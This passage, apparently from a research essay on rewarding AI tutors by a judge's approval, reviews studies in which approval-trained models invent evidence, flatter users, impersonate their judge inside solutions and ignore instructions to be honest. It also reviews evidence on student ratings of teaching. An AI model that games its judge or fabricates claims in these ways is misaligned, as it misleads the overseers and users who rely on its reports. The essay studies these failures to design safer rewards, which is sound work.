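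In their repair of the original study, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the reading run that used verdicts on arguments, or the programming run. They found that the code for the programming run cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The original paper's first author told them that withholding the story from the reward model followed earlier debate research, in which human judges had not read it either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument.

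People with the passage in front of them did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the models' training was unlikely to reward honesty, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

A tutor has effectively read the story while its judge has not, and neither run matches that situation. In the original run neither the model nor the reward model had the full story, and in the repaired run both did. These experiments therefore don't show what happens when a well-informed model trains on the approval of a judge who can't check it, which is the question that matters most for tutoring.

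### A chatbot trained on its users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can produce misleading systems, and say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

The best-known case is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

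OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the incident does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It does resemble tutoring in that the ratings came from people who had just been talking to the model, much as a judge might rate a lesson right after taking it. The company's usual measurements also looked good, as they would for developers of an AI tutor who tracked only approval.

### Rewarding a prosecutor for belief

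A cleaner test is to reward a model purely for changing a listener's mind, when researchers know exactly which facts the model has. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* did this with 1,221 criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model playing the prosecutor receives a numbered list of the evidence and has three turns to persuade a second model, the juror, which reports a probability of guilt after each turn. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. An auditor compares the prosecutor's speeches with the list and counts the claims that aren't on it.

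The researchers trained prosecutors with four and eight billion parameters. For a stubborn juror who began at a 10% chance of guilt, the largest possible increase in belief was 0.90. Over 100 training steps, the average increase rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented claims rose roughly sixfold over the same steps, as mentioned earlier. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although the latest trials in the collection took place in 1913.

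The prosecutor was instructed to be honest. The juror was told that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that any evidence it presented was true, and the juror couldn't see the list. This setup makes fabrication unusually easy, and fabrication would probably have been less rewarding if the juror could look things up. But a judge who knows little about liver toxicity also has to take many of a tutor's case studies on trust.

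Scepticism alone did not protect the juror from invented evidence. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. A judge who demands stronger evidence but cannot check it may encourage the tutor to invent it.

After training, the prosecutors also invented more in conversations that the training had not included. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tested them as an estate agent persuading a buyer to visit a house and as a nutritionist advising a tired patient. The increase was substantial in both roles, and the larger model's count of inventions more than doubled.

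#### Lying or confusion?

A prosecutor that invents a witness might recognise that the witness does not exist, or it might have lost track of what is on the list. To find out which, the researchers collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true. They asked once in a neutral setting, with the evidence shown, and once mid-trial, just before the point where the prosecutor had made the claim.

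The claims that models invented late in training were easier to recognise as false than the ones they invented early. But models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of false claims, and worse still in the middle of a trial. Some of the invention therefore looks more like confusion than deliberate deception. If the same thing happened to a tutor, asking it whether its lesson was accurate would become less useful as training went on.

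#### What reduced the inventions

Instructions and good examples helped at first. The researchers gave the prosecutor definitions of 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones, and in some runs also fine-tuned it on speeches that used only acceptable tactics. The most successful combination reduced forbidden tactics by 45% before reinforcement learning began. Once training rewarded belief again, the models soon went back to the forbidden tactics. In some transcripts the prosecutor wrote in its private reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, then used it in the speech.

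The prosecutor learned to detect false claims almost perfectly, but this training barely changed how often it used forbidden tactics. Recognising an invented claim is evidently not enough to stop a model from making one when the reward still favours it.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic was the most effective single measure. It cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but it also reduced the models' gains in persuasiveness. The penalty worked better against pressure, such as telling the juror what probability to report, than against distortion of the facts. Combining the penalty with the list of tactics and a set of clean examples from a stronger model gave the best trade-off. Forbidden tactics fell by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger, while belief shifts still grew by 31% and 49%.

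All of this requires an auditor that has the list of evidence. The drug tutor's field may have nobody who could be that auditor, just as it may have nobody who could apply Shapira and colleagues' penalty for endorsing false beliefs.

### Persuading people about politics

The jurors in those trials were language models, and people might respond differently. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after. The model's task was to move them toward a position the researchers had chosen in advance.

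The researchers compared two ways of making open-weight models more persuasive. The first was supervised training, in which a model learned to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.26 points on a 100-point scale, too little to distinguish from zero. The second used a reward model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would persuade the participant. At every turn the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points. It raised a small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models averaged only 0.63 points.

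Selecting the best of 12 replies is a mild form of optimisation because it leaves the model unchanged. It still rewards replies that move people toward the system's view, and it worked on real people. Copying successful conversations did not work, which suggests that the feedback about belief caused the effect.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide facts and evidence, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. The open-weight models also made about one more claim per conversation when the reward model was used to choose their replies. Across 466,769 claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made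 their claims less accurate.

This result suggests that bad teaching can be hard to recognise by its style. A conversation full of specific facts looks like a good lesson even when some of the facts are wrong, and a participant who didn't already know them has little basis for spotting the errors.

When the researchers contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so a tutor's influence could last long enough to affect many later verdicts. But the participants did not go on to judge anything, and most political questions have no answer key. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after hearing a good argument may have learned something, even if the argument contained a wrong figure.

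### When the judge is another model

Model judges are cheap enough for researchers to run training much longer and compare many judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems. A smaller Gemini model read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

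Training on the judge's approval at first raised the model's accuracy from slightly below 66.7%, the judge's own score on the problems, to a peak of 72.6%. An otherwise similar run that rewarded correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so rewarding approval produced more than half as much improvement as rewarding correct answers. After its peak, the approval-trained model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

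The model had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic reacting to the work. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's own replies shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Developers with no answer key would not have known when to stop training, because they could not have seen from the reward that accuracy had peaked.

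Training on a judge's approval can also override a model's instructions. Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers, but it soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won approval more easily. For much the same reason, the Old Bailey prosecutor ignored an instruction to be honest. Whether a model learns to be honest or to invent things seems to depend on which wins the judge's approval more easily.

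It helped to have the same model also play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. The critic had to be limited to 150 words or fewer, because longer critiques won almost every time regardless of merit. With a weaker judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution it was attacking.

One of their smaller experiments comes closer to teaching. They rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it to judge them itself. So the difficult part was passing that knowledge on to a judge that was hard to persuade. A tutor with a good reward may have the same problem.

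#### Errors that fool more than one judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used an even simpler loop. A Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to produce more of the answers it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer in a rigid format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%.

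After two rounds of training on approval, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers (t − f) fell from 0.31 to 0.06, which removed most of the incentive to be right, as lesson B does. When Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

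The effect does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma, a model from another family, the judge's acceptance rose in three of the five runs. The effect also shrinks when the model is usually right, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers. When the Qwen model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only nine points. The danger is therefore mostly on hard questions, which are also the ones where a judge might want a tutor.

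Llama and Gemma judges also accepted Qwen's wrong answers more often after training. A panel that accepted an answer only when judges from all three model families agreed let through 65% of the wrong ones, up from 44% before training. Using the panel's verdict as the reward taught the model to convince judges from all three families.

The false acceptance rate fell from 72% when the judge was told to recompute the problem to 1% when it had to write down its own answer before considering the one it was shown. Zhou explains that the judge could solve about 93% of these problems but tended to go along with whatever solution it was shown.

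A drug judge who has never learned the chemistry has no answer of their own to commit to. Zhou tested a similar case on programming problems, using a small judge that usually got them wrong. Making this judge commit to an answer first widened the gap between acceptance and true quality from 59 points to 64, while a larger judge's gap narrowed from 38 to 23. So committing first helps only once a judge knows the subject reasonably well. A good lesson might get a judge to that point, although Zhou did not teach the judges anything.

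### Does the judge's strength matter, or the gap?

A tutor for judges would know more than its judge by design, so it matters whether exploitation depends on how good the judge is or on how far ahead the trained model is. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge is easier to exploit. When they prevented their judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the model learned to fool it much sooner. But these limits both weakened the judge and widened the gap between it and the model, so the result does not show which of the two mattered.

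In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by pairing small models with judges of different sizes and families, in 12 combinations. The task was again school mathematics. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters. The second column gives the judge's discrimination before training, which is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

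| Judge (parameters) | Discrimination | Model's accuracy | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (1.5 billion) | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| OLMo (1 billion) | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Llama (3 billion) | 0.76 | 33% → 11% | 45% → 91% |
| OLMo (7 billion) | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen (3 billion) | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
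| Qwen (7 billion) | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

With better judges the model lost less accuracy, but Wang detected no improvement. With the weakest judges it lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Across all 12 combinations, no average gain in accuracy exceeded four points. Rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by about five points, so rewarding the judge's approval instead limited that model's improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its lack of improvement is little evidence about the effect of rewarding approval.

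The accepted mistakes were often ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the best judge in the table accepted the answer.

Wang's judges answered yes or no immediately, whereas Kenton and colleagues' standard judge worked through each solution before answering. This probably helps explain why training on approval raised accuracy for a while in their experiment but hardly at all in Wang's, although the models and problems also differed.

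Wang compared two pairs to test whether the gap between judge and model determines how soon the judge is fooled. One judge was 6.3 times the size of the model it judged, and the other was 4.9 times the size. The judge with the bigger advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner, when it should have lasted longer if the gap were the deciding factor. The other judge was better in absolute terms. A second comparison showed the same pattern. However, twelve combinations are too few to separate the explanations statistically, and only one included a judge smaller than the model, so the case most like tutoring is barely tested.

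If Wang is right that the judge's own quality matters more, teaching judges looks more promising. A lesson that made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones would offer some protection even if the tutor stayed far ahead. But a bad lesson would also do more harm. Lesson B lowers the judge's discrimination, so the rest of training would rely on a weaker judge.

### Which of the judge's mistakes spread

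Developers usually train a system on some judged answers and hope it behaves well on the rest, so it matters which of the judge's errors carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance examined this in 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). Their models answered short factual questions and earned one point if a judge accepted the answer, nothing if the judge rejected it, and half a point for saying "I don't know".

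When a lenient judge accepted an isolated wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Correct verdicts also carried over poorly. A judge that knew the answers improved the model's replies to new questions by only about one in a hundred.

A judge's mistakes about a whole category spread widely. Before training, a Llama model reliably named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire and Belgrade as the capital of Yugoslavia. Its 750 training questions included 12 about former states that it answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the capitals of former states that it had previously known, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know",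 it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

To check the cause, Yue and Vance took a grader that accepted as many answers as an answer key would and changed only its verdicts on those 12 questions. The trained model refused 5% of the former capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. The trained models also refused most of the former capitals that their own judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges shared the same doubt. The usual statistics, overall accuracy and the share of "I don't know" answers, did not show the problem because they looked much the same as under an equally strict grader without the blind spot.

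These were right answers that the judge rejected, whereas an approval reward mainly encourages wrong answers that the judge accepts. The evidence that misplaced approval spreads in the same way is weaker. In all eight runs with a grader that favoured long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions, but length is a matter of form, not a belief about the world.

In most of these experiments, the judge's standards were fixed before training, and the system was rewarded for a single answer or conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did change their minds, but nobody asked them to assess later answers. If a lesson wrongly teaches the drug judge that a certain ring is harmless, the judge will make errors about a whole category, the kind of errors Yue and Vance found to spread. They had to change the 12 verdicts by hand, but a tutor might change them with one sentence.

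## Can the people being taught tell good teaching from bad?

An approval reward would be fairly safe if judges could tell which lessons had taught them something. Universities have relied on students to judge this for decades through end-of-course ratings of their teachers, and researchers have compared the ratings with what the students learned. This is a mild test, because nobody trained those teachers on their ratings as developers would train an AI tutor. If ratings don't track learning among ordinary teachers, they are unlikely to track it after an algorithm has searched for lessons that earn high ratings.

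### Cadets who could not choose their professor

Comparing a teacher's ratings with the grades of the same teacher's students proves little, because strong students may seek out certain teachers and some teachers mark generously. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids both problems by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns cadets to calculus professors at random. All the cadets follow the same syllabus and sit the same exam, and the professors divide the marking by question, so nobody can be lenient with their own class. The cadets must then take courses that build on calculus, such as aeronautics, even if they plan to study humanities.

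Carrell and West could therefore measure each professor by the students' results in calculus and, separately, by their results in later courses. Professors whose students did better in calculus tended to get higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36), but those whose students did better in later courses tended to get lower ratings (−0.31). Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

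One item on the form asked cadets directly how much they had learned. Cadets whose professors scored well on it also tended to do worse in later courses, although the evidence for this item was weaker than for some others.

The professors all see the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suspect that some of them teach to it. Cadets taught by professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus than those taught by newer professors but better in later courses, which fits that explanation. But cadets who got a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder afterwards. In that case, a poor calculus teacher would look good when judged by results in later courses, and the students' low ratings might have been fair.

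The small size of the effects is another reason for caution. Being taught by a professor one standard deviation better raised a cadet's calculus result by about 5% of a standard deviation, or 0.6% of the points in the course, which few students could notice. Carrell and West also report a rank correlation of −0.68 between their two measures of a professor, but the variances in their own model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the data are compatible with zero. The −0.31 for ratings relies on the same estimates of individual professors. Carrell and West's milder conclusion in an earlier version, which covered all subjects, seems safer. They called ratings "poor predictors" of later results.

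### Why demanding teachers get lower ratings

A similar study in Milan found a stronger effect. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, used records from Bocconi University, which assigned the students who entered in 1998 to a new random class for each compulsory course. They measured a teacher's effectiveness by how well the students did in their other compulsory courses from then on. Across 230 classes, a teacher who was one standard deviation more effective got ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well on the teacher's own exam got higher ratings, even though students filled in the rating forms before taking it. Braga and colleagues also reported a negative correlation between effectiveness and ratings in their 2014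 article.

Their explanation is that good teaching makes students work. In their model, a teacher devotes a share μ of the course to real teaching and the rest to drilling for the exam. A student who puts in effort e gets

grade = μ·h(e) + (1 − μ)·x

where h(e) is the grade that effort earns under real teaching, and x is the grade that drilling gives everyone without any effort. The student's satisfaction is the grade minus the cost of the effort, e²/(2η), where η is larger for abler students.

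Suppose that h(e) = e and that drilling is worth 0.6. A teacher who only drills gives every student a satisfaction of 0.6. Under a teacher who never drills, a student with η = 1 does best to put in one unit of effort. This earns a grade of 1.0, but the effort reduces satisfaction by 0.5, leaving 0.5. That student therefore prefers the teacher who drills, despite learning less and getting a lower grade. An abler student with η = 2 puts in two units of effort and earns a grade of 2.0. Subtracting 1.0 for the effort leaves a satisfaction of 1.0, so this student prefers the teacher who never drills.

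The model therefore predicts that more able students will penalise good teaching less. In the Bocconi classes with the most high scorers on the entrance test, effective teaching lowered ratings only about a quarter as much as it did overall. The forms were anonymous, so Braga and colleagues could compare classes but not individual students. They also found lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests that students were partly reporting their mood.

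The drug judge is probably not studying chemistry for enjoyment. If the judge resembles the weaker student, a tutor rewarded for the judge's ratings would learn to skip the exercises that teach the most.

### How much information ratings carry

The traditional view of ratings is much more favourable. The evidence for it comes from courses where several instructors teach separate sections and all the students take the same exam, so researchers can check whether the sections with the highest ratings also get the best results. In 1981, Peter Cohen averaged 68 such comparisons and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results. Reviews and teaching guides have cited the figure ever since as evidence that students can recognise good teaching.

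Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that small studies had inflated this figure, which Cohen had calculated by giving every study equal weight. Some studies compared as few as five sections. With five, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals prefer significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to report very high correlations. One study of five sections reported about 0.9, while the largest study that Uttl and colleagues collected, with 190 sections, found 0.04.

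When Uttl and colleagues kept only Cohen's studies with at least 30 sections, the correlation fell to 0.27. A statistical correction for the small studies also gave 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. At that correlation, ratings would account for about 7% of the variation in exam results between sections. A later review by Feldman had found a correlation of 0.57 between exam results and ratings of how well prepared and organised the teacher was, but the same correction reduced it to 0.05.

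Uttl and colleagues' own meta-analysis, which includes newer studies, found no significant correlation, and they conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. That seems too strong, since their reanalysis of Cohen's data leaves a modest positive correlation. The studies also compared ratings with exam results in the same course, and the cadets and the Bocconi students likewise gave higher ratings to teachers whose classes did better on those exams. Ratings probably do carry a little information about how ready a class is for the final exam. The negative results concern what students can do in later courses, which is closer to what developers want from a judge who has to assess new molecules.

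A weak positive correlation would also be a poor basis for training a tutor, because it comes from data on human teachers, most of whom are trying to teach and not just to win high ratings.

### The feeling of learning

End-of-course ratings reflect many things, including the professor's humor and the time of the lecture. Experiments on single lessons can test more directly whether people know when they have learned something. Many of these experiments compare lectures with active classes, in which students spend much of the time working on problems themselves.

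In the best-known study, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) taught undergraduates through both lectures and active classes. Students in the active classes felt they had learned less but did better on a test. A plausible reason is that students who struggle with a problem notice their mistakes and may take the effort as a sign of failure. Students who listen to a fluent lecture can follow each step and may never find out that they could not have produced those steps alone.

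Other studies find a similar gap in perceptions. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Those figures don't show which group was right. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) also tested what students knew, though with only 39 participants. Some tutorial groups took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, while others only heard about the experiment and analysed someone else's data. The active groups knew more and felt more confident, but did not give the workshop better evaluations.

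Medical students gave the opposite result. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, they felt they learned more in interactive sessions than in lectures, and enjoyed them more. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, though the subject matter could also explain the difference. Students with stronger academic records did not respond differently. One might expect a difference if the Bocconi result reflects ability, so experience as a learner may matter more than grades.

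The feeling of learning is therefore not always wrong. Whether learners feel they learn more from better or worse teaching seems to depend on who they are and what they are studying, and developers would have to test them to find out.

### Doing well with an AI and without it

AI help makes self-assessment harder, because a person can succeed at a task when the AI did most of the work. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) separated the person's work from the AI's by having 118 people discuss with a language model how to solve a problem, then carry out a solution without it. Participants tended to do better after working with models that had higher benchmark scores, but there were large exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a distinct ability that needs its own training. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' critic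 could recognise right solutions long before it could convince a judge of them. Developers therefore can't assume that the model that knows the most chemistry will be the best chemistry tutor.

Help can even leave people worse off. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). In that study, unrestricted access to a general-purpose chatbot could improve students' performance while they had the chatbot but impair it afterwards. A version with guardrails, which kept students working on the problems themselves, avoided much of the harm.

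Li and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in adults playing Othello, a board game in which the player with more discs on the 64 squares at the end wins. In the second of two experiments, 111 people finished a game with help from GPT-5.5, which had the best next move and would give it to anyone who asked. They then played two similar positions alone. Another 100 people played all three positions without help.

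The players with an assistant finished the first game with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for those without. In the two later games, their advantage shrank to a quarter of a disc, too little to distinguish from zero. Yet the players who had been helped earlier rated their success in those later games at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, while the others rated theirs at 2.51.

Among the players who had help, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). When playing alone, 11 of the 29 who had won with the assistant (38%) reached the group's median score, compared with 45 of the 68 who had lost with it (66%).

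How people used the assistant helps explain this. Players who kept asking for the next move scored higher with help and lower alone. Players who often explained their own thinking did no better with help, but they did better afterwards. One of them learned from the assistant that diagonal captures count, but only because the player had mistakenly told it that White could not take a certain corner.

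These are correlations, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who thought aloud may have been people who would have studied the board carefully anyway. Li and colleagues measured some signs of skill before the help began. These signs did not explain the result, but they also barely predicted how well people played.

Four players, whom the researchers picked as extreme examples, show how ratings can go wrong. The table shows how each player rated their own success, from 1 to 7.

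| Player | Discs with help | Rating after help | Average discs alone | Rating after playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 6 | 24 | 1 |
| B | 41 | 7 | 36 | 7 |
| C | 41 | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| D | 19 | 2 | 36 | 5 |

In a 68-second conversation, Player A sent "Where?!" and then "now?" four times. Player D asked about general principles, never asked for a move, and tied for the best unaided score in the study. But D called the assistant "not helpful" because it kept recommending that D think about the opponent's options when D wanted to know which move was best. A tutor trained on reviews like D's would learn to tell students which move to make.

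The ratings became much more accurate once people had played alone, which took no great insight because the final board showed them whether they had won. Across the whole study, people's ratings of their success in the unaided games had a correlation of 0.41 with their scores. People could tell a good game from a bad one, but the group that had received help still overrated itself relative to the group that had not. This is a problem for an approval reward because training compares the rewards that different lessons earn, and it can favour the wrong lesson even when ratings are informative about individual players.

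### Judges who answer what they know and defer on the rest

People in oversight experiments usually accept or reject an AI's answers instead of rating it as a teacher. A study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. That looks like evidence that talking to a model improves people's judgement.

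Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. People may simply answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m of all questions, known and unknown alike, this strategy gives

share correct = k + (1 − k)m

On 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows 30 answers and guesses the rest gets about 47 right, and a model that is right 70% of the time gets 70. If the person uses the model's answers for the 70 questions they don't know, together they get 30 + 49 = 79. This beats either alone, although the person never assessed an argument or caught a mistake on any question they could not already answer. On harder questions, where the person knows only two answers in 100, they would get about 71 right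 together, barely more than the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this in the original transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Each extra exchange was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. Harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring. On a second test, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, conversation length made no clear difference. People would rarely have known those answers themselves, so the strategy could not have helped much there, and some of the original benefit may have been real.

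Their own main experiment is the closest of these studies to tutoring judges. They recruited 106 British freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually right. After seeing each answer, they spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

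The group with GPT-4's guidance was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Accepting every answer would have been right 75% of the time. Domain experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. A model that gets a surgical problem wrong may also fail to suggest the questions that would expose the error.

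People's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they saw it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But several participants wrote that they had become more confident in the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. One supposed that the AI must be right because there was "no information which specifically disputed" its answer. Someone who doesn't know the law of evidence may read the decisive rule without realising that it applies.

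These people did the work and still could not see the mistake, so their problem is different from disliking effort. Recognising an error often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. As Uttl and colleagues recount, Kruger and Dunning asked Cornell University students how well they had done on tests of skills such as logic and grammar. The weakest students thought their D or F work deserved a B or better. Some overestimation would appear even if everyone guessed at random, because the person with the lowest score can only guess too high. But the drug judge has the same difficulty recognising errors whether or not people are generally overconfident.

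If developers had rewarded GPT-4 for moving people toward its answers, the 20 minutes of research would have increased its reward for wrong answers too. So giving a judge more time to study isn't enough to make approval safe. The judge also has to be able to find and recognise evidence that could prove the tutor wrong.

### Whose approval, and when?

The timing of approval probably matters more than the wording of the question. Asking cadets how much they had learned did not fix their ratings. People did change their judgments when they got evidence that did not come from the AI. Players A and C drastically changed their view of their own success after an unaided game, and the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment learned to ignore a bad adviser when they saw the correct answers.

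Braga and colleagues suggest collecting student ratings later, after students have had time to learn whether the teaching was useful. They warn that by then students may misremember the course or take revenge for a low grade. Waiting also doesn't help if the learner never sees evidence of whether the teaching was good. A judge who wrongly approves compounds for a year without ever seeing a toxicity result would presumably still recommend the tutor.

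Knowledgeable raters seem to judge teaching better, based on the Bocconi classes with many able students and perhaps on the medical students. Braga and colleagues propose giving the best students' opinions more weight, or having an outside professor watch recordings of the teaching. Developers could similarly use a panel of chemists to rate a tutor. This would work only while the tutor stays within what those chemists know, and judges who know enough to rate a lesson well need it least.

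The most informative approval would therefore come from a judge who already knows a fair amount, has since worked through new cases without the tutor, and has learned from an independent source which ones they got right. But developers who arranged this would already have the judge's results, and could reward the tutor for those instead of for the judge's approval.

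## How would a reward for the judge's later answers work?

Under a held-out reward, it doesn't matter what the judge thinks of the lesson. Developers look only at how much better the judge does afterwards, without the tutor. For the drug tutor, one round could go as follows:

1. Before the lesson, the judge estimates how likely each of 20 compounds is to damage the liver. A laboratory has already tested them, but the judge hasn't seen the results.
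2. The tutor gives its lesson.
3. The developers take away the tutor and everything it wrote.
4. They draw 20 new compounds at random from the laboratory's records, leaving out any that came up in the lesson.
5. The judge makes new estimates, and the developers score both sets against the laboratory's results.
6. The tutor's reward is the second score minus the first.

If the lesson wrongly taught that a ring is harmless, the judge will do badly on every test compound with that ring, and the tutor will lose reward. Under an approval reward, the tutor would have received reward for the same mistake.

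The tutor is gone by the third step, so the judge can't score well by agreeing with it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a judge who believes whatever an AI system says. In the paper's trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent while providing no oversight.

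Developers also control the mix of questions. Suppose the test shows the judge a list of verdicts on new compounds, half of them right and half wrong. If the judge accepts right verdicts at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then

judge accuracy = ½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f)

The judge's score on this test depends on t − f, the gap that also gives a tutor its incentive to be right, and no longer on the tutor's own accuracy, p. The judge would score 90% after lesson A from the acceptance model and 57.5% after lesson B.

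### Earlier versions of the idea

A commenter on an online forum imagined a market in explanations. Testers look for people with a particular skill and pay the students who show the most of it. The students pay for the explanations that seem to have improved their results. The commenter noticed that explainers might bribe testers to write tests that suited the explainers' students. Another weakness is that students decide which explanations helped them, so explainers are still paid for a kind of approval, although students give it after seeing their results.

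The 2025 proposal *Teaching Teachers How to Teach* bases the reward on students' exam results, not their opinions. It suggests starting with the strategy of a simple game. Students can consult the explanation during the exam, so the reward measures how useful it is as a reference, not how much they would remember. The proposal also has no test before the lesson. This doesn't change which explanation scores highest if the student and the questions stay the same, but when different judges take different lessons, a tutor could get credit for a judge who already knew the chemistry.

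Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters before and after the lesson but did not use the scores to train AlphaZero to teach. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) did train a tutor on such scores, with the tutor teaching school mathematics to a small language model. The student attempts a problem 16 times before any teaching, so the tutor cannot inflate its reward by making the first score worse. The two then discuss a similar problem for up to 22 turns. For the final test, again with 16 attempts, the researchers replace everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder, so the student sees only its own side of the conversation. They divide any gain by the room left for improvement, so going from 60% to 80% earns as much as going from 90% to 95%.

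### Why ask for probabilities?

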